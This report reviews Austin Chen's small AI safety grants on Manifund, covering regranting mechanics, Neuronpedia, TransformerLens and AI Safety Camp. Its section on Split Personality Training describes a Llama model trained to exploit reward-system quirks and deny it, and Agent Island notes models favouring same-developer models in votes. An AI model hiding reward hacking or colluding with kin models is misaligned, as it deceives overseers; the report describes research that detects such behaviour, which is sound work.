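# Austin Chen's AI safety grants on Manifund: what he funded, why, and what came of it

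## How Chen gives money through Manifund

Austin Chen is a software entrepreneur who co-founded Manifold, a prediction market where users trade on future events. He is also the co-founder and chief executive of Manifund, a charity that runs a public website for funding projects. Many of these projects concern AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and Chen is one of their funders. Most of his grants are between $100 and $10,000, and he often explains them in a comment on the project's page.

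Manifund says it has given $18 million to 520 projects so far. Of that, $5.64 million went through regrantors, who each receive a budget of donors' money and decide how to grant it, subject to Manifund's review. Chen had such a budget from the start of the regranting programme in 2023.

### From proposal to payment

Anyone can ask for money on the site. The applicant writes a public proposal with a funding goal, a deadline and a minimum amount the project must raise before any money is paid out. The applicant also signs a grant agreement, according to Manifund's guide for applicants. Donors and regrantors then make offers on the project's page and can question the applicant in the comments. If the offers reach the minimum by the deadline and Manifund approves the project, Manifund pays out the money. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

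In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen asked for $90,000 for a training programme for newcomers to the field, with a minimum of $20,000 and a closing date of 6 March 2026. If offers had totalled only $19,000, the project would have received nothing. Early donors therefore pay nothing if too few others join, and a late offer can release all the earlier ones by bringing the total up to the minimum.

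Manifund must also approve each grant. Under its *Grant Agreement*, an offer is only a recommendation to Manifund, which reviews the application after the applicant signs and may still decline to pay. The agreed sum is a maximum. Recipients must return what they do not spend and report every six months if Manifund asks, and Manifund can demand repayment from anyone who misled it. When it launched the regranting programme, Manifund described its screening as a check that a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission, which is a much narrower test than whether the project deserves the money. Manifund wrote in 2025 that money could reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor's recommendation.

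### Regrants, donations and retroactive grants

A donor gives their own money, while a regrantor directs money that somebody else has already given to the charity. Donors can choose which regrantors to back but can't veto their grants, and Manifund may keep up to 5% for its costs, according to Manifund's *Ways to give*. Regrantors can't keep the money for themselves. Manifund marks gifts to a regranting budget as "not withdrawable" on profile pages such as *Neel Nanda*, which belongs to an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind.

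The distinction matters when judging Chen's record, because a person may spend a budget more freely than their own savings. It has also become less clear. In *Why self-fund your regranting* (2026), Manifund invited people to become regrantors of their own money if they had at least $50,000 to give.

Only some of Chen's grants are clearly labeled with the source of the money. When he gave $2,500 in 2023 to Neuronpedia, a website for research into how neural networks work internally, he wrote that it came from his "own regrantor budget". That budget was $50,000, in a round of about $2 million that included $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. Manifund also lists Chen and Joel Becker as the regrantors behind $5,310 for Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI.

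Chen also gave $1,000 to an earlier round of AI Safety Camp. In his comment on Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, he called it a "small donation" but didn't say whether the money was his own or came from his regranting funds. The word "donation" is weak evidence that it was his own, because regrantors use the term loosely. Marius Hobbhahn, another regrantor, wrote of "donating" $25,000 that he said came from his regranting funds.

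It is unclear whose money Chen was giving in two grants of $10,000 each in June 2025. One went to AI Digest, a site of interactive explainers about AI, and the other to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk. Chen did not identify the source in his comments. Manifund lists both as regrants in its public index, *Where regrantors give*, but does not say there who funded his budget, and he was not among the first ten regrantors it announced for 2025.

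Chen described the Neuronpedia payment as a retroactive grant, which pays for work already done, and justified the AI Safety Camp grant by the same principle. The argument for retroactive grants is that funders can see what worked much more easily than they can predict what will, and that people who expect a reward later have a reason to start now. Impact certificates are a more elaborate version, in which investors buy shares in a project at the outset and a donor may later buy them at a price that reflects what the project achieved. Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives an example in which an investor pays $3,000 for half of a pandemic-forecasting project. The project succeeds, a foundation values it at $18,000, and the investor sells the half for $9,000. The investor can give the $6,000 profit only to charity.

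Manifund noted in its review of 2023 that the idea has well-known advocates, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But after three certificate programmes, Manifund reported in 2024 that investors were hard to interest and that it had found no case where certificates led to better funding decisions. Chen still has some faith in the principle. In a 2026 conversation with Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong, he outlined an ideal system that would be "more impact cert-like" or closer to venture capital, in which large donors periodically decide whom to fund by looking at past performance.

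For his own retroactive grants, Chen looks at finished work and pays something for it, without shares or investors. The payment cannot have caused that work, so any effect has to come afterwards, by helping the recipient continue or by persuading other people that good unpaid work will find a funder. A single small grant can do only a little to persuade them.

### What Chen looks for

Chen set out his idea of a good regrant most fully in 2025, in notes he added to *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review by his colleague Jesse Richardson. Richardson praised three AI safety regrants and picked three others that seemed a poor fit for the programme. Chen wanted regrants to resemble angel investments, the small early cheques that individuals write to start-ups before larger investors do. The three poor fits reminded him of "post-Series A top-ups", extra money for a company that professional investors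 have already backed. He argued that even if an established organisation spends such a grant well, other funders learn nothing new from it, because its quality is "already priced in".

The model case was Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,200 in 2023, its first research funding. Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland told Manifund that the money let the group start months earlier and that the public endorsements probably helped it win larger grants. Chen contrasted this with $200,000 for Epoch AI, $250,000 for a publishing platform of the Center for AI Safety and $100,000 for SaferAI, all organisations with other backers. He said that another fund or a direct gift could have done the same job, though he did not call these bad grants.

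From these cases he drew four warning signs: a grant of $100,000 or more, a recipient that already has plenty of money, a single regrantor, and a regrantor who is extremely busy. He then qualified nearly all of them, saying that concentrating money on one bet is sometimes right, a proven organisation may use the next dollar better than a new one, most regrants come from only one regrantor anyway, and busy people tend to be busy because they are good. He also recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which regrantors agreed that the projects were good but each waited for someone else to pay. After these qualifications, he is left with a preference for funding projects early, which is loose enough to permit most grants.

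Manifund told its 2025 regrantors that good regrants are often "local, small & fast": found through the regrantor's own contacts, made to groups that have raised less than about $1 million, and paid when a delay would do harm. The charity did not want its donors' money merely to replace grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, would have made. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a bet on diminishing returns, in which many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Chen often emphasizes speed. In Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, he wrote in July 2026 that he had been on both sides of grant applications and knew how much an early "yes" can matter.

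He does not always keep to these standards. Chen had already given AI Digest $10,000 when Joel Becker reported that Chen was "a bit concerned" that other funders could easily consider the project. Becker, who put about $72,000 of his regranting budget into AI Digest, disagreed because he thought the usual funders were too unambitious about it.

### The grants of 2025 and 2026

Manifund's public index of regrants for April 2025 to June 2026 lists 30 grants by Chen, totaling about $92,000. Half of them, worth about $56,000, went to AI projects. Manifund rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars. The projects were classified as AI or other for this report, based on their titles.

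| Period | AI projects | Other projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Asterisk blogging fellowship $10,000; AI Digest $10,000; AI 2027 forecasting team $5,000; Coordinal Research $5,000; *Out of This Box*, an AI safety musical $3,000; Split Personality Training $1,000 | Calibration City $5,000; Coursetexts $3,000; Animal Advocacy Innovation Hub $500 and $500; sleep experiment with orexin $500 | $43,500 |
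| Jul–Sep 2025 | Feature film on gradual disempowerment $3,000; AI safety TikTok channel $2,000; TransformerLens $2,000; Systems that "give a damn" $1,000 | None | $8,000 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Isolating knowledge of weapons of mass destruction in language models $3,000; thebes' model tinkering $3,000 | Organ donation $5,000; prediction market interfaces $2,000; animal forecasting tournament $1,000 | $14,000 |
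| Jan–Mar 2026 | Safe AI Germany $5,000; Agent Island $2,000 | Civitech Incubator $10,000; aCFAR $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | LLMMatrix forecasting benchmark $750 | Integral Altruism $3,000; vibecamp $1,000; TELL $500; nohotdog.love $500; ending male chick culling $400 | $6,150 |
| Whole cycle | $55,750 | $35,900 | $91,650 |

TELL, a tool for detecting AI-written text, is the only project that is hard to classify. Counting it as an AI project would bring the total to sixteen projects worth $56,250. The index covers only the regranting programme, so these figures exclude anything Chen may have given by another route.

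In the same cycle, the whole programme paid out $2.0 million in 146 grants. Chen made about a fifth of the grants but gave less than 5% of the money. His grants averaged about $3,000, compared with nearly $14,000 across the programme. Half of them went outside AI. Manifund raises money for the programme as AI safety regranting, but the rules don't officially limit which causes grants can support.

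Other regrantors also funded fourteen of the fifteen AI projects in the same cycle, all but Safe AI Germany, and in each of the fourteen at least one of them gave as much as Chen did or more. Angel investors often invest together too, and Chen sometimes gave first. He gave $2,000 to Agent Island, an environment for studying how AI agents cooperate and fight, three months before Ryan Kidd gave $3,000. For most of these projects, though, his was one of several grants and was usually small.

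### Operator and funder

Chen runs Manifund, approves projects on it and gives money to some of those he approves. Under AI Digest's proposal, he wrote, "Excited to approve this project, and contribute a bit of funding myself!" Manifund reviews grants partly to catch regrantors' mistakes, but in a case like this Chen is reviewing his own grant.

Manifund's rules also cover a related problem, regrantors who fund their own work. In the fuller of two published versions, Manifund allows grants to projects that a regrantor advises or otherwise takes part in, but holds them to "a more rigorous bar" and generally forbids regrantors to pay their own salaries. In the shorter version, it promises only "more scrutiny". In both, Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason but names no separate reviewer for grants that its own staff recommend. Richardson also discussed regrantors funding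 their own work, citing the $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks had given to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent but wanted extra scepticism toward such choices. Hendrycks disputed the grant's place on the list, arguing that the project was only weeks old.

Chen does disclose personal ties. In a comment on Manifund, he recommended $1,500 for an attempt to build a company run by AI, enough to bring the project to its minimum funding. He noted as a conflict of interest that he had worked closely with the project's founder, Rachel Shu, when she directed Mox, the San Francisco workspace that Manifund runs.

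The 2023 launch post drew a broader objection, that Manifund was giving budgets to people close to the organisation. Chen acknowledged the potential conflict and said he had his own $50,000 budget mainly so that he would use the product he was building. When someone suggested that $5,000 or $10,000 might be enough for that, he answered that $10,000 covers a month or two of one person's salary, or about one regrant. He was inclined to dismiss arguments based on appearances and told the critics to look at the grants themselves.

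## Research tools and independent researchers

Chen gave Neuronpedia $2,500 in July 2023, in one of his best-documented grants. Neuronpedia was then a web game that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had already built, and it later became a platform for interpretability research. Chen has since made several similar grants to people who write research software or run experiments on their own, often in their spare time.

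### Neuronpedia as a game

Players tried to work out what individual neurons do in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A neuron is a single unit of the network that is more active on some words than on others. The player saw passages that strongly activated one neuron and typed a short explanation of what the passages had in common. Software from OpenAI then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word, and scored the explanation by how closely the prediction matched the real activity.

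Chen mostly praised the website and its maker. Web apps were among the things he felt most confident judging, and he found this one polished, with "delightful animations" and a good interface for a complicated idea. He liked that Lin had built a working demo before asking for money and had a long record of releasing useful apps. He estimated that the three or four weeks of engineering would cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates, so he was paying between an eighth and a quarter of the market price.

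He was much less sure how useful the game would be. He couldn't tell whether it was fun enough to spread on its own, and he had "an even weaker sense" of whether it would help technical AI safety. He invited regrantors who knew the field to comment.

Anton Makiievskyi, another Manifund user, liked the game enough to ask for a subscription, but he did not see how naming neurons would make AI safer. He also asked whether a network could write the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 had written the existing explanations, but they weren't very good, so he wanted human help. He hoped that lessons from a small model would carry over to larger ones, where people might, for example, find a group of neurons involved in violent actions and reduce its influence. Lin added that he was not an expert and was fairly new to AI.

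The first results partly supported him. When Neuronpedia opened to the public, Lin reported that players had written more than 3,000 explanations during the test period and that over half had beaten GPT-4's. But the scoring was crude, so a win over GPT-4 was weak evidence that the player had understood the neuron better. Lin admitted that if a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, as in "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" would often outscore the more accurate "cat with a color before it".

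### From game to research platform

Another problem with the game, which better scoring could not fix, was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short explanation fits them. Researchers were starting to get around this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment.

At a given layer, GPT-2 Small represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of 768 numbers, *x*. An SAE approximates that list as a sum:

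*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each *a* is zero or a positive number that measures how active that feature is on this word. The constant *b* is the same for every word. There are usually many more features than the original 768 numbers. In the standard version, training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the *a*'s. The penalty pushes most of them to zero, so only a few features account for any one word. These features are often much easier to interpret than neurons. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, gave as examples a feature for words that start with "M" and one for phrases associated with Northern England and Scotland.

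The game already included about 3,000 working features from three other researchers when it opened to the public. Then Lin and Bloom uploaded Bloom's SAEs, which added about 295,000 feature pages, or "dashboards". Players had written only about 20,000 explanations by then and could hardly have kept up. Lin dropped the game and turned the site into a tool for interpretability researchers, with automatic explanations as one of its main services. Makiievskyi had been on the right track with his question, even though GPT-4's explanations in 2023 were poor.

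A researcher who wants to understand a feature can open its dashboard, see the texts that activate it most and read an automatic explanation. To test the explanation of the Northern England feature, the researcher might type in a sentence about Newcastle upon Tyne and then one about Newcastle in Australia. If both activate the feature, it may respond to the name rather than the region. Researchers can also search with a text to find the features that are active on it. In early 2024 Lin also hoped to let users hold a feature at a chosen level and watch how the model's output changed.

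The site saves researchers from generating and hosting these pages themselves. Lin compared it to the shared databases that biologists use to look up genes and proteins.

### Neuronpedia's later funding

After Chen gave Lin $2,500, Joel Becker congratulated Lin on a grant from "EV", which Lin said was worth $25,000. "EV" probably stands for Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's grant programme. But it could also stand for Effective Ventures, a charity in the effective altruism (EA) movement, and Lin later described his funding as a short-term grant from "an EA fund". Chen committed first, so he was not copying the larger funder, but Lin would probably have received the $25,000 soon afterwards even without Chen's grant.

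By 9 February 2024 that money had run out and Lin was paying for the site himself. He was working on it more than 70 hours a week, and he asked donors on Manifund for $250,000 to cover a year. None of them gave anything, and Lin's account history from late 2025 lists Chen's $2,500 as the only donation to the project. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other technologies, funded it instead. Later funders included OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

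In a 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund described Neuronpedia as open-source infrastructure that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Manifund had a reason to present its successes well because it was using them to raise money, but the list of later funders also suggests that specialists found the site useful.

When Lin closed the Manifund page in 2025, he thanked Chen and the Manifund team as his first donors. Chen replied that he considered the grant one of his "most prescient". That seems fair as a judgement of Lin, whose skill at building websites Chen had praised in 2023, but less so of the idea, which Chen had doubted and Lin later abandoned. There is also little sign that Lin would have stopped without the $2,500, since he had built the game before he had any funding and kept the site going with his own money when the grants ran out.

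### Who funded Joseph Bloom

Austin Chen backed Neuronpedia, and Marcus Abramovitch backed Bloom. Manifund's 2026 appeal lists the two together, with grants of $2,500 and $25,000 "from Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch". This could easily be read as joint funding, but Manifund says the grants were separate, and the names are in the same order as the grants.

Bloom's account shows two donations of $25,000 and six small ones totaling $1,400, less than 3% of the $51,400 he received. In a progress report on Manifund, he called "Dylan / Marcus" his "two significant funders". The account history doesn't include the small donors' names, so Chen may have been one of them.

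Bloom's funding mattered to Neuronpedia because he changed his plans while living on it. He had proposed to study models trained to act in simple grid worlds. After about four months, he thought this work was going slowly and asked both main funders whether he could switch to SAEs in language models, and they agreed. He then trained the SAEs that filled Neuronpedia with features, at an estimated cost of about $400 for a set of twelve. Abramovitch and Dylan deserve the credit for letting him switch. Chen contributed to the collaboration by backing Lin.

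### An essay worth $100 or $10,000

Chen had much less information when Chris Leong asked for a retroactive grant for an essay, "Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches". Leong had published it on the forum LessWrong to encourage more people to try technical alignment research, and particularly to look for surprisingly easy ways to make progress. He argued that the essay would be worth more than he was asking for if it had even a 2% chance of leading someone to a result comparable to those it discussed.

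Chen replied that he liked retroactive funding more than almost anyone he knew, but that he couldn't tell whether this essay was worth $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The best signals he could find were its high score from LessWrong readers and Bloom's comments on it. He offered $100 and said he would consider more if someone gave him good evidence.

Bloom then wrote that the field was not short of "ambitious, optimistic people" and that other posts had already made the case for this kind of research. He wanted more results like those Leong had described and doubted that paying people to promote them was a good use of money. This weakened one of Chen's two signals, Bloom's interest in the essay, because Bloom did not think such essays deserved grants.

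Leong was instead considering what payment would lead him to write more. He reasoned that if one post in five was a hit, each hit would have to earn him about a week's funding to justify spending a full day on every post. He wanted to lower his minimum to $700 and his goal to $2,000, but he saw that letting applicants change the terms after an offer would invite abuse.

It is unclear whether Leong ever received the $100. No money would be released until pledges reached a minimum of more than $700, so Chen's offer depended on other donors, and Bloom's comment would not have helped attract them.

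### Software for other researchers

In August 2025 Chen gave about $2,000 to TransformerLens, a software library that researchers use to load a language model and read or change its internal activity. Neel Nanda created it, and Bryce Meyer was maintaining it. Fitting each new type of model into the library's own code took a lot of rewriting and checking. On Manifund, Meyer proposed a "bridge" that would attach to the original model and leave its code unchanged. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for an assistant, with a full goal of $30,000.

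Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply and gave about $13,000, enough for those two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that some of his own projects would benefit. Chen donated later, after a commenter pointed out that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from the research groups METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Chen thanked him for the comment and said he had "just made a small donation in support as well". Chen gave no other reason and seems to have relied on the endorsement.

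The project delivered what Meyer had promised, but later and under another maintainer. Meyer released a test version and then stepped back, and Jonah Larson took over in February 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the finished release on 17 April, with support for 48 model architectures and about 9,000 models. Meyer had said the previous version supported 200 models. Nanda paid for the first months of work, and Chen's money went toward continuing it.

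Chen also backed Theia Vogel, a programmer known online as thebes, who experiments with language models as a side project. Vogel wrote repeng, a library for making steering vectors, which are directions that a researcher adds to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The new proposal on Manifund was mainly about model diff amplification. This technique compares the scores that a model gives to each possible next word before and after a round of training, then exaggerates the difference:

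amplified score = score after + *α* × (score after − score before)

A larger *α* strengthens the effects of the training, so a rare bad behavior the model learned may become common enough to notice. For $5,000, Vogel would write a tutorial and basic tools. For $10,000, Vogel would also try to make the method work in vLLM, a program for running models quickly, and for $20,000 or more would do the same for steering vectors.

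Becker had asked Vogel to apply. He wanted to pay skilled tinkerers who are sceptical of AI risk to publish what they find, because he thought both sceptics and safety researchers would read it and "everybody converges to truer beliefs". Chen's own reason was that he had seen Vogel's work before and was excited that the proposal had appeared on Manifund.

Manifund lists Chen's grant as $3,000, a rounded figure. Vogel's Manifund account shows a $2,500 donation that fits it, out of $26,402 in total. The total was enough for the most ambitious version of the plan, which Vogel expected to take 6 to 12 months. All of the money was still in the account in early 2026, and by the summer Vogel had not posted a progress report on the project's page. Vogel may well have done some of the work without reporting it there, so this is too little evidence to call the grant a failure.

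### Experiments on language models

In May 2025 Chen gave $1,000 for Split Personality Training, a method for getting a model to reveal misbehaviour it has learned to hide. Florian Dietz had developed the idea in a research training programme and asked on Manifund for money to test it. Marius Hobbhahn added $2,000. Dietz then wrote that he could now pay for the commercial language model calls he needed and would start in his free time. Chen doesn't seem to have explained this grant.

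The method gives a model a small set of extra weights that researchers can switch on and off. The model first answers a user with these weights off. Researchers then switch them on and insert a short instruction, and a second "honest persona" reviews the answer. This persona can draw on the model's internal state as well as the text. Because the extra weights are off while the model answers the user, training the reviewer can't make those answers worse.

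*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Bad answers it caught | Good answers it cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dishonest model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
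| Best honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

In his final report on Manifund, Dietz compared 96% accuracy with a baseline of 0%. This overstates the gain, because the 0% covers only bad answers, while the 96% is an average over good and bad answers. On that average, the dishonest model scored 50% by approving everything, and an ordinary Llama scored 72%. The improvement is still large, but it rests on one training run for each setup, and the team reported the result for the best of several instructions.

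The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper for 2026. Dietz said he had spent the Manifund money mostly on generating training data, which fits the team's method of using a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write prompts and reviews for more than 28,000 examples. But in a research report, Dietz credited the project's funding to Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder that backed the research after Chen and Hobbhahn had helped him get started.

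Chen's grant may have been more decisive for Agent Island, a game in which language models talk, form alliances and vote each other out, as in the television show *Survivor*. Connacher Murphy's proposal had a funding minimum of $2,000 and a goal of $15,000. Chen gave about $2,000 in February 2026, so he may have met the minimum alone. Murphy had done the project largely without outside money until then, and he thought $2,000 would be enough for a basic version of the benchmark. He estimated that a five-player game with leading models would cost $0.67, so $2,000 would pay for about 3,000 games. Chen's reasons for this grant are also unclear.

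Murphy (2026) published the results in May, in a paper also called *Agent Island*. He ran 999 games with 49 models, seven to a game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, about three times as many as expected by chance. In the final vote, a finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get a vote from a model by the same developer than from a model by another developer. This favouritism complicates the rankings, because Murphy's scoring method assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Murphy had also wanted to find out whether the models would try to hijack each other with hidden instructions, but left that for later work. He thanked Manifund and BlueDot Impact, a charity that runs AI safety courses, for their grants.

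### A company run by AI

In 2026, Chen recommended $1,500 for Rachel Shu's AI-run company through a funding programme called Sunlight, after recommending $100 through another called Community Choice. He wrote on Manifund that he had become much more interested in companies that AI systems run and own. He was watching a proposed law in Delaware, although a prediction market gave it only about a 20% chance of passing by July 2027. He probably meant the state's plan for an "artificial intelligence company". A commentary in Fortune (2026) defended that plan, arguing that a legal identity would create a clear target for responsibility and damages. In the meantime, Chen wanted people to try building these companies under ordinary corporate law.

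Chen thought Shu was more interested than he was in demonstrating scary capabilities, while he hoped for a company that could make a profit in the real world. He still considered it reasonable to spend a small sum to try the idea sooner. No results have been published so far. In his conflict-of-interest note, Chen disclosed their work together at Mox and their time as housemates.

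## AI Safety Camp and the dispute over pausing AI

In the winter of 2024–25, Chen gave $1,000 to AI Safety Camp, a training programme for newcomers, mostly because of its reputation. He had no way to test the camp himself, as he had done with Neuronpedia's website before funding it. He also explained on Manifund why he was not giving more, and two of the camp's organisers and one former participant replied.

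The camp runs online, and participants spend about three months on a team project alongside a job or a degree. Each project has a lead, who proposes it, writes a plan with help from the organisers and chooses a team from the applicants. Leads must work on their own projects, and those leading research projects need some research experience. A year of a PhD is enough, according to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, has contrasted it with MATS, a more selective programme that pairs participants with well-known researchers. There are few such researchers, so MATS can't easily grow, whereas the camp can add projects whenever more people offer to lead one.

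### Why the camp needed small donors

Some of the camp's earlier funding came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In a proposal on Manifund, the organisers explained that they then set aside $255,000 in case they had to give it back. In June 2023 they froze a year's pay for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, but could use it only for participants' stipends.

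In January 2024, Ellen and Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they could not afford to work unpaid again. Donors on Manifund had offered $7,000, which they would get back unless others offered $21,000 more. The appeal succeeded, and Ellen's account shows about $68,000 in donations for the tenth edition. That edition cost $189,000, and the organisers found other money for the rest.

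By the end of the year they were raising money again. Ellen, Linsefors and Robert Kralisch (2024), in *Funding Case*, described what they could do for the 11th edition at four levels of funding:

| Raised | Projects | What the money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | No full edition, but a basic income of $18,000 each for Ellen and Kralisch while they support projects |
| $40,000 | 25 | A full edition, with pay of $30,500 each for the same two organisers |
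| $70,000 | 35 | A third organiser |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member |

The pay at the two lower levels includes about $21,000 left over from earlier camps. Increasing the funding from $70,000 to $300,000 would have added only five projects, because the extra money was for stipends. Linsefors put stipends at 76% of the full budget in a reply under a second appeal, Ellen's *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (2025). The organisers argued that stipends free young researchers from side jobs. Chris Leong, who wrote the essay for which Chen had offered $100, had led a project at the camp and found that his stipend eased his worries about money. Tristan Williams, another former lead, thought there was reasonable doubt about paying stipends at all.

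### Chen's comment and the replies

Chen said he supported the camp because many people liked it, it had a long track record, and it was well endorsed. He wanted to reward people who had done good work, "under the principle of retroactive funding".

The principle fits this grant only loosely. The money would pay Ellen and Kralisch to run the next edition, while Linsefors, who had done much of the earlier work, was leaving. If the fundraiser had missed its $15,000 minimum, Chen's donation would have been returned to him, even though it was meant to reward past camps. In practice, he was using the camp's record to judge how future camps would go, as most donors do.

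Chen said he had no view of his own on the camp's quality, did not know the organisers and knew few participants, so he was mostly deferring to what he had read online. Former participants provided some evidence on Ellen's page. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, wrote that without the camp's sixth edition he would probably have started working in AI safety a year or more later, and might never have done so. The project he began there lasted another two years. JJ Hepburn thought the camp had brought forward his full-time work in the field by at least 18 months. These accounts are specific, but people who got little from a training programme are less likely to comment on its fundraiser. Linsefors had mentioned elsewhere that one participant in a recent edition regretted joining.

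Chen was also "quite confused" that other donors were not more enthusiastic. He wondered whether the camps had become worse, "as Oli claims", or whether the organisers had simply done less well at raising money. Ellen answered that the camp's income had always been erratic and that donations were coming in faster than at the same stage a year earlier. He also reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had turned down the camp's main application, although one of its reviewers had called themselves "a big believer in this project". Linsefors blamed the general shortage of money since FTX collapsed. Bushnaq was inclined to ignore the usual funders because, he said, they had doubted the camp since its first edition, when many people thought AI safety training programmes were unnecessary, and had been wrong each time.

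Linsefors's departure also worried Chen, though he suspected a vicious circle in which organisers leave for lack of funds and the shortage of organisers then deters funders. She replied that she was tired of organising, as usually happened after she had run the same event a few times. She still thought the camp was great.

### Habryka's criticism

"Oli" is Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund. Another user copied his explanation into the discussion of the January 2024 appeal. Habryka had looked mainly at the proposed leads and their teams for one edition, which he thought was 2023's, and almost none of them excited him. He considered funding only the few he liked, but they were such a small fraction that he recommended against a grant. He felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he thought the new leads were markedly worse. The camp was also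 relying more on its leads than before, so he did not think its past results were a good guide.

Habryka's criticism directly challenges Chen's reason for giving. If the format changed and the leads got worse, a good record from 2018 to 2021 is weak evidence about 2025. The earlier work may still have deserved a reward, and Habryka never claimed otherwise.

Linsefors did not dispute that the camp's bar was low. She said the organisers accept every project that meets a minimum standard because the format lets them add projects without making them compete. She expected people to disagree strongly about which projects were useless, and she thought most newcomers would learn more from working on a mediocre project than from studying alone. For the ninth edition, the organisers had rejected a third of the proposals for stopping or restricting AI and a fifth of the others. They admitted they had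 been less selective than they wanted because they were working as volunteers.

Thomas Kwa, a commenter on the same appeal, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason not to fund the camp. Among the papers the camp listed as its own, he found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. Linsefors answered that most of the camp's value lay in what participants learned and did afterwards. Her example was Marius Hobbhahn, a former participant and a founder of Apollo Research, whose many later papers are not on the list.

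The dispute is partly about what the camp produces. Habryka judged the projects, while Linsefors cared mostly about the people. If the people matter most, weak projects do less harm, but Leong, who was grateful to the camp, argued that they may still teach bad habits. He wanted stricter selection because newcomers need to learn which research is worth doing, and he doubted that they could judge this for themselves. Linsefors said the organisers already required every project to have a plausible account of how it would help. For the 12th edition, Ellen promised "more rigorous evaluation of research assumptions" when people apply, which is part of what the critics wanted.

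Habryka gave a different main reason in late January 2025, after Chen had commented. Ellen believes that nobody can make a sufficiently advanced AI safe, and Habryka found Ellen's arguments for this incomprehensible and had lost confidence in his judgement. Ellen objected that Habryka had judged him without showing what was wrong with the arguments. Linsefors said Ellen had never accepted a project that she would have rejected. Bushnaq also thought Ellen was wrong on the technical question but donated anyway. He had taken part in the camp while Ellen was promoting these ideas and had found it "fantastic".

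### Stopping, pausing or going faster

Habryka thought campaigning to stop AI was reasonable, but Chen disliked it. He was "specifically hesitant" to fund the stop and pause projects that Ellen supports, because he thought they polarised people. He added that if he had to choose a side, he might conclude that "AGI sooner would be good", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He ended his comment by saying that he held none of these thoughts strongly and could imagine deciding the camp deserved much more money.

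Ellen replied that only about five of the camp's projects in each of the last two years were about stopping or pausing AI, and about five times as many were on other subjects. But he also wrote that, as an organiser, he was most excited by the prospect of more pause projects like these. He argued that even if safety researchers can eventually solve the problem, a slowdown gives them more time. He asked Chen whether the polarisation came from the idea of pausing or from the way people campaigned for it, and why getting AGI sooner would be good. He guessed that Chen might expect faster development to leave fewer competing kinds of AI. Chen doesn't seem to have answered, so his reasons for favouring earlier AGI remain unclear.

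Linsefors supported all the stop and pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the camp's website. She agreed that campaigners should polarise people as little as possible, but thought that not trying to slow AI was no longer an option. Unlike Ellen, she also wanted people to keep working on technical solutions.

How much of Chen's money would go to projects he disliked depended on how much the camp raised. With $15,000, the camp would have supported two organisers, one of whom worked on slowing AI. In a full edition, that work would have been a smaller part of the programme. Ellen gave donors a different reason to hold back, saying that some former participants had gone to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which he considered harmful. A donor who wanted AGI sooner might have seen those jobs as a benefit.

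In July 2023, Chen had sounded much warmer about a campaign to halt AI. Manifund's newsletter that month listed Holly Elmore, who was leaving a research job to organise a movement for an AI moratorium, among its favourite applicants in need of money. Chen called her track record "stellar" and wrote that her decision to start her own online fundraiser showed an entrepreneurial spirit that gave him confidence in her.

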